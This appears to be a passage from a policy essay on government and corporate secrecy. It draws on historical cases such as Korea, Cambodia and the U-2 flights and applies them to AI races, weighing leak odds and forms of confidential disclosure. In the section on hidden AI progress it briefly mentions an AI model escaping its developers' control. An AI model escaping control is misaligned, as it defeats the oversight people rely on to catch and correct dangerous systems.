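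After a late disclosure in 1973, Americans directed their anger at their own government and did not call for revenge on North Vietnam. Other late disclosures didn't lead to escalation either. Bush's accusation against Iran in 2007 didn't create support for a war, and Syria did nothing when Israel admitted in 2018 to bombing the reactor. But governments chose the timing of both disclosures, and probably waited until disclosure seemed safe. Secrets can be more dangerous when they come out at a time nobody has chosen. The U-2 flights were exposed after nearly four years, and the exposure contributed to the collapse of a summit.

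None of these cases isolates the effect of delay. Hedgecock and Sukin's experiment concerned when a target finds out about an attack, not how long a government that knew about it kept quiet. On present evidence, late exposure looks more dangerous to the leaders who hid the secret than to peace, at least once the conflict is over.

Leaders who expect a long conflict should still take the risk seriously. Suppose the chance of a leak is 10 percent a year, and the cost of a cover-up, k in the earlier inequality, starts at 5 and grows by 5 every year. With the other original numbers, state B does better by staying silent if the secret must last three years, but not if it must last four.

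### What else goes unseen when AI progress is hidden

A hidden air battle was dangerous to the outside world mainly because it might escalate, but a hidden AI model could also be dangerous if it fails or escapes its developers' control, even when no rival reacts. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing is likely to promote secrecy and so hinder robust public debate about the risks. They add that secrecy in the United States and China has not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race.

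If two rivals keep quiet about each other's models, outside researchers can't look for flaws in them, and regulators can't require precautions against dangers they haven't heard of. Advanced laboratories in Ding's model already withhold more of their safety warnings, and collusion would also stop rivals from revealing what a developer had hidden. Rendall and colleagues point out that responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious one may determine the outcome. Secrecy leaves fewer people able to notice that a developer is being reckless.

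Silence about the Soviet pilots in Korea did not have this drawback, because telling the public about them would not have made anyone's aircraft safer. Telling researchers about a flaw in a model may help to fix it. If silence about a model lowers the chance of a war by 2 percentage points but raises the chance of an equally bad accident by 3, it does more harm than good, even if the rivals have judged the danger of war correctly.

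### Telling a few people

Governments and companies can share a secret with a limited group instead of telling no one or making it public. How much of the benefit of silence they keep depends on who is in the group.

| Form of disclosure | What it keeps of the benefit of silence | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A company reports confidentially to its own government | Nearly all, because the public and foreign hawks learn nothing | Officials who want to win the race may ignore the hazard |
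| Ministers brief a few legislators behind closed doors | Most, unless the legislators are hawks or talk to the press | Legislators may be unable to check what they hear or to act on it |
| Outside experts examine a model under a duty of secrecy | Most, if they report only the hazards | They depend on the developer for access |
| The government admits that it keeps such secrets and publishes its rules | Less, because rivals and hawks learn what silence may mean | Citizens can judge the rules but not the particular case |

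Confidential reporting works best for hazards. An official who learns that a model helps people attack power stations can warn the operators without saying which company built it or how far ahead it is. Confidential reporting works less well as a check on the government. If officials already want to go faster, a secret report of a breakthrough may lead them to speed up, and nobody outside will know enough to object.

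Closed briefings give elected critics a chance to object, but they may achieve little. On Nixon's orders, Kissinger told a handful of congressional leaders about the bombing of Cambodia, which then continued for over a year. The Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversaw the military, later received false information. A briefing is a check only if the legislators can demand the original records, hear from dissenters like Knight, and cut off money or force publication.

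A closed briefing can also provoke hawks. If the secret is a rival's lead in AI, the briefing informs some of the people most likely to demand a race. But the briefing might help restrain the government if the secret is a dangerous flaw in a model from its own country.

Each extra person who knows the secret also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of talking, independently of the rest. The chance of a leak is then 18 percent if 20 people know and 45 percent if 60 do. The second figure is just below the level at which silence stopped being worthwhile in the original example. Briefing a small committee can therefore keep most of the benefit of silence, but briefing all 535 members of Congress would make a leak almost certain.

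A time limit would help with some of the remaining problems. If the law required the government to publish a secret after, say, five years unless an independent body extended the delay, leaders would know that voters would eventually judge them. A rival would also know that its intervention would come out, which would reduce the moral hazard a little. But five years is a long time in AI. If the delay is short enough for researchers to study a model while people still use it, the secret may come out while escalation is still a danger.

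All these arrangements also leave out people in other countries. The Intercept (2023) published evidence of previously unreported American attacks that killed or wounded hundreds of Cambodian civilians between 1969 and 1973. A congressional briefing would not have given those civilians a say. If an AI accident could spread across borders, a closed briefing in Washington or Beijing would leave most of the people at risk uninformed. A confidential warning to other governments might be the only way to help those people prepare.
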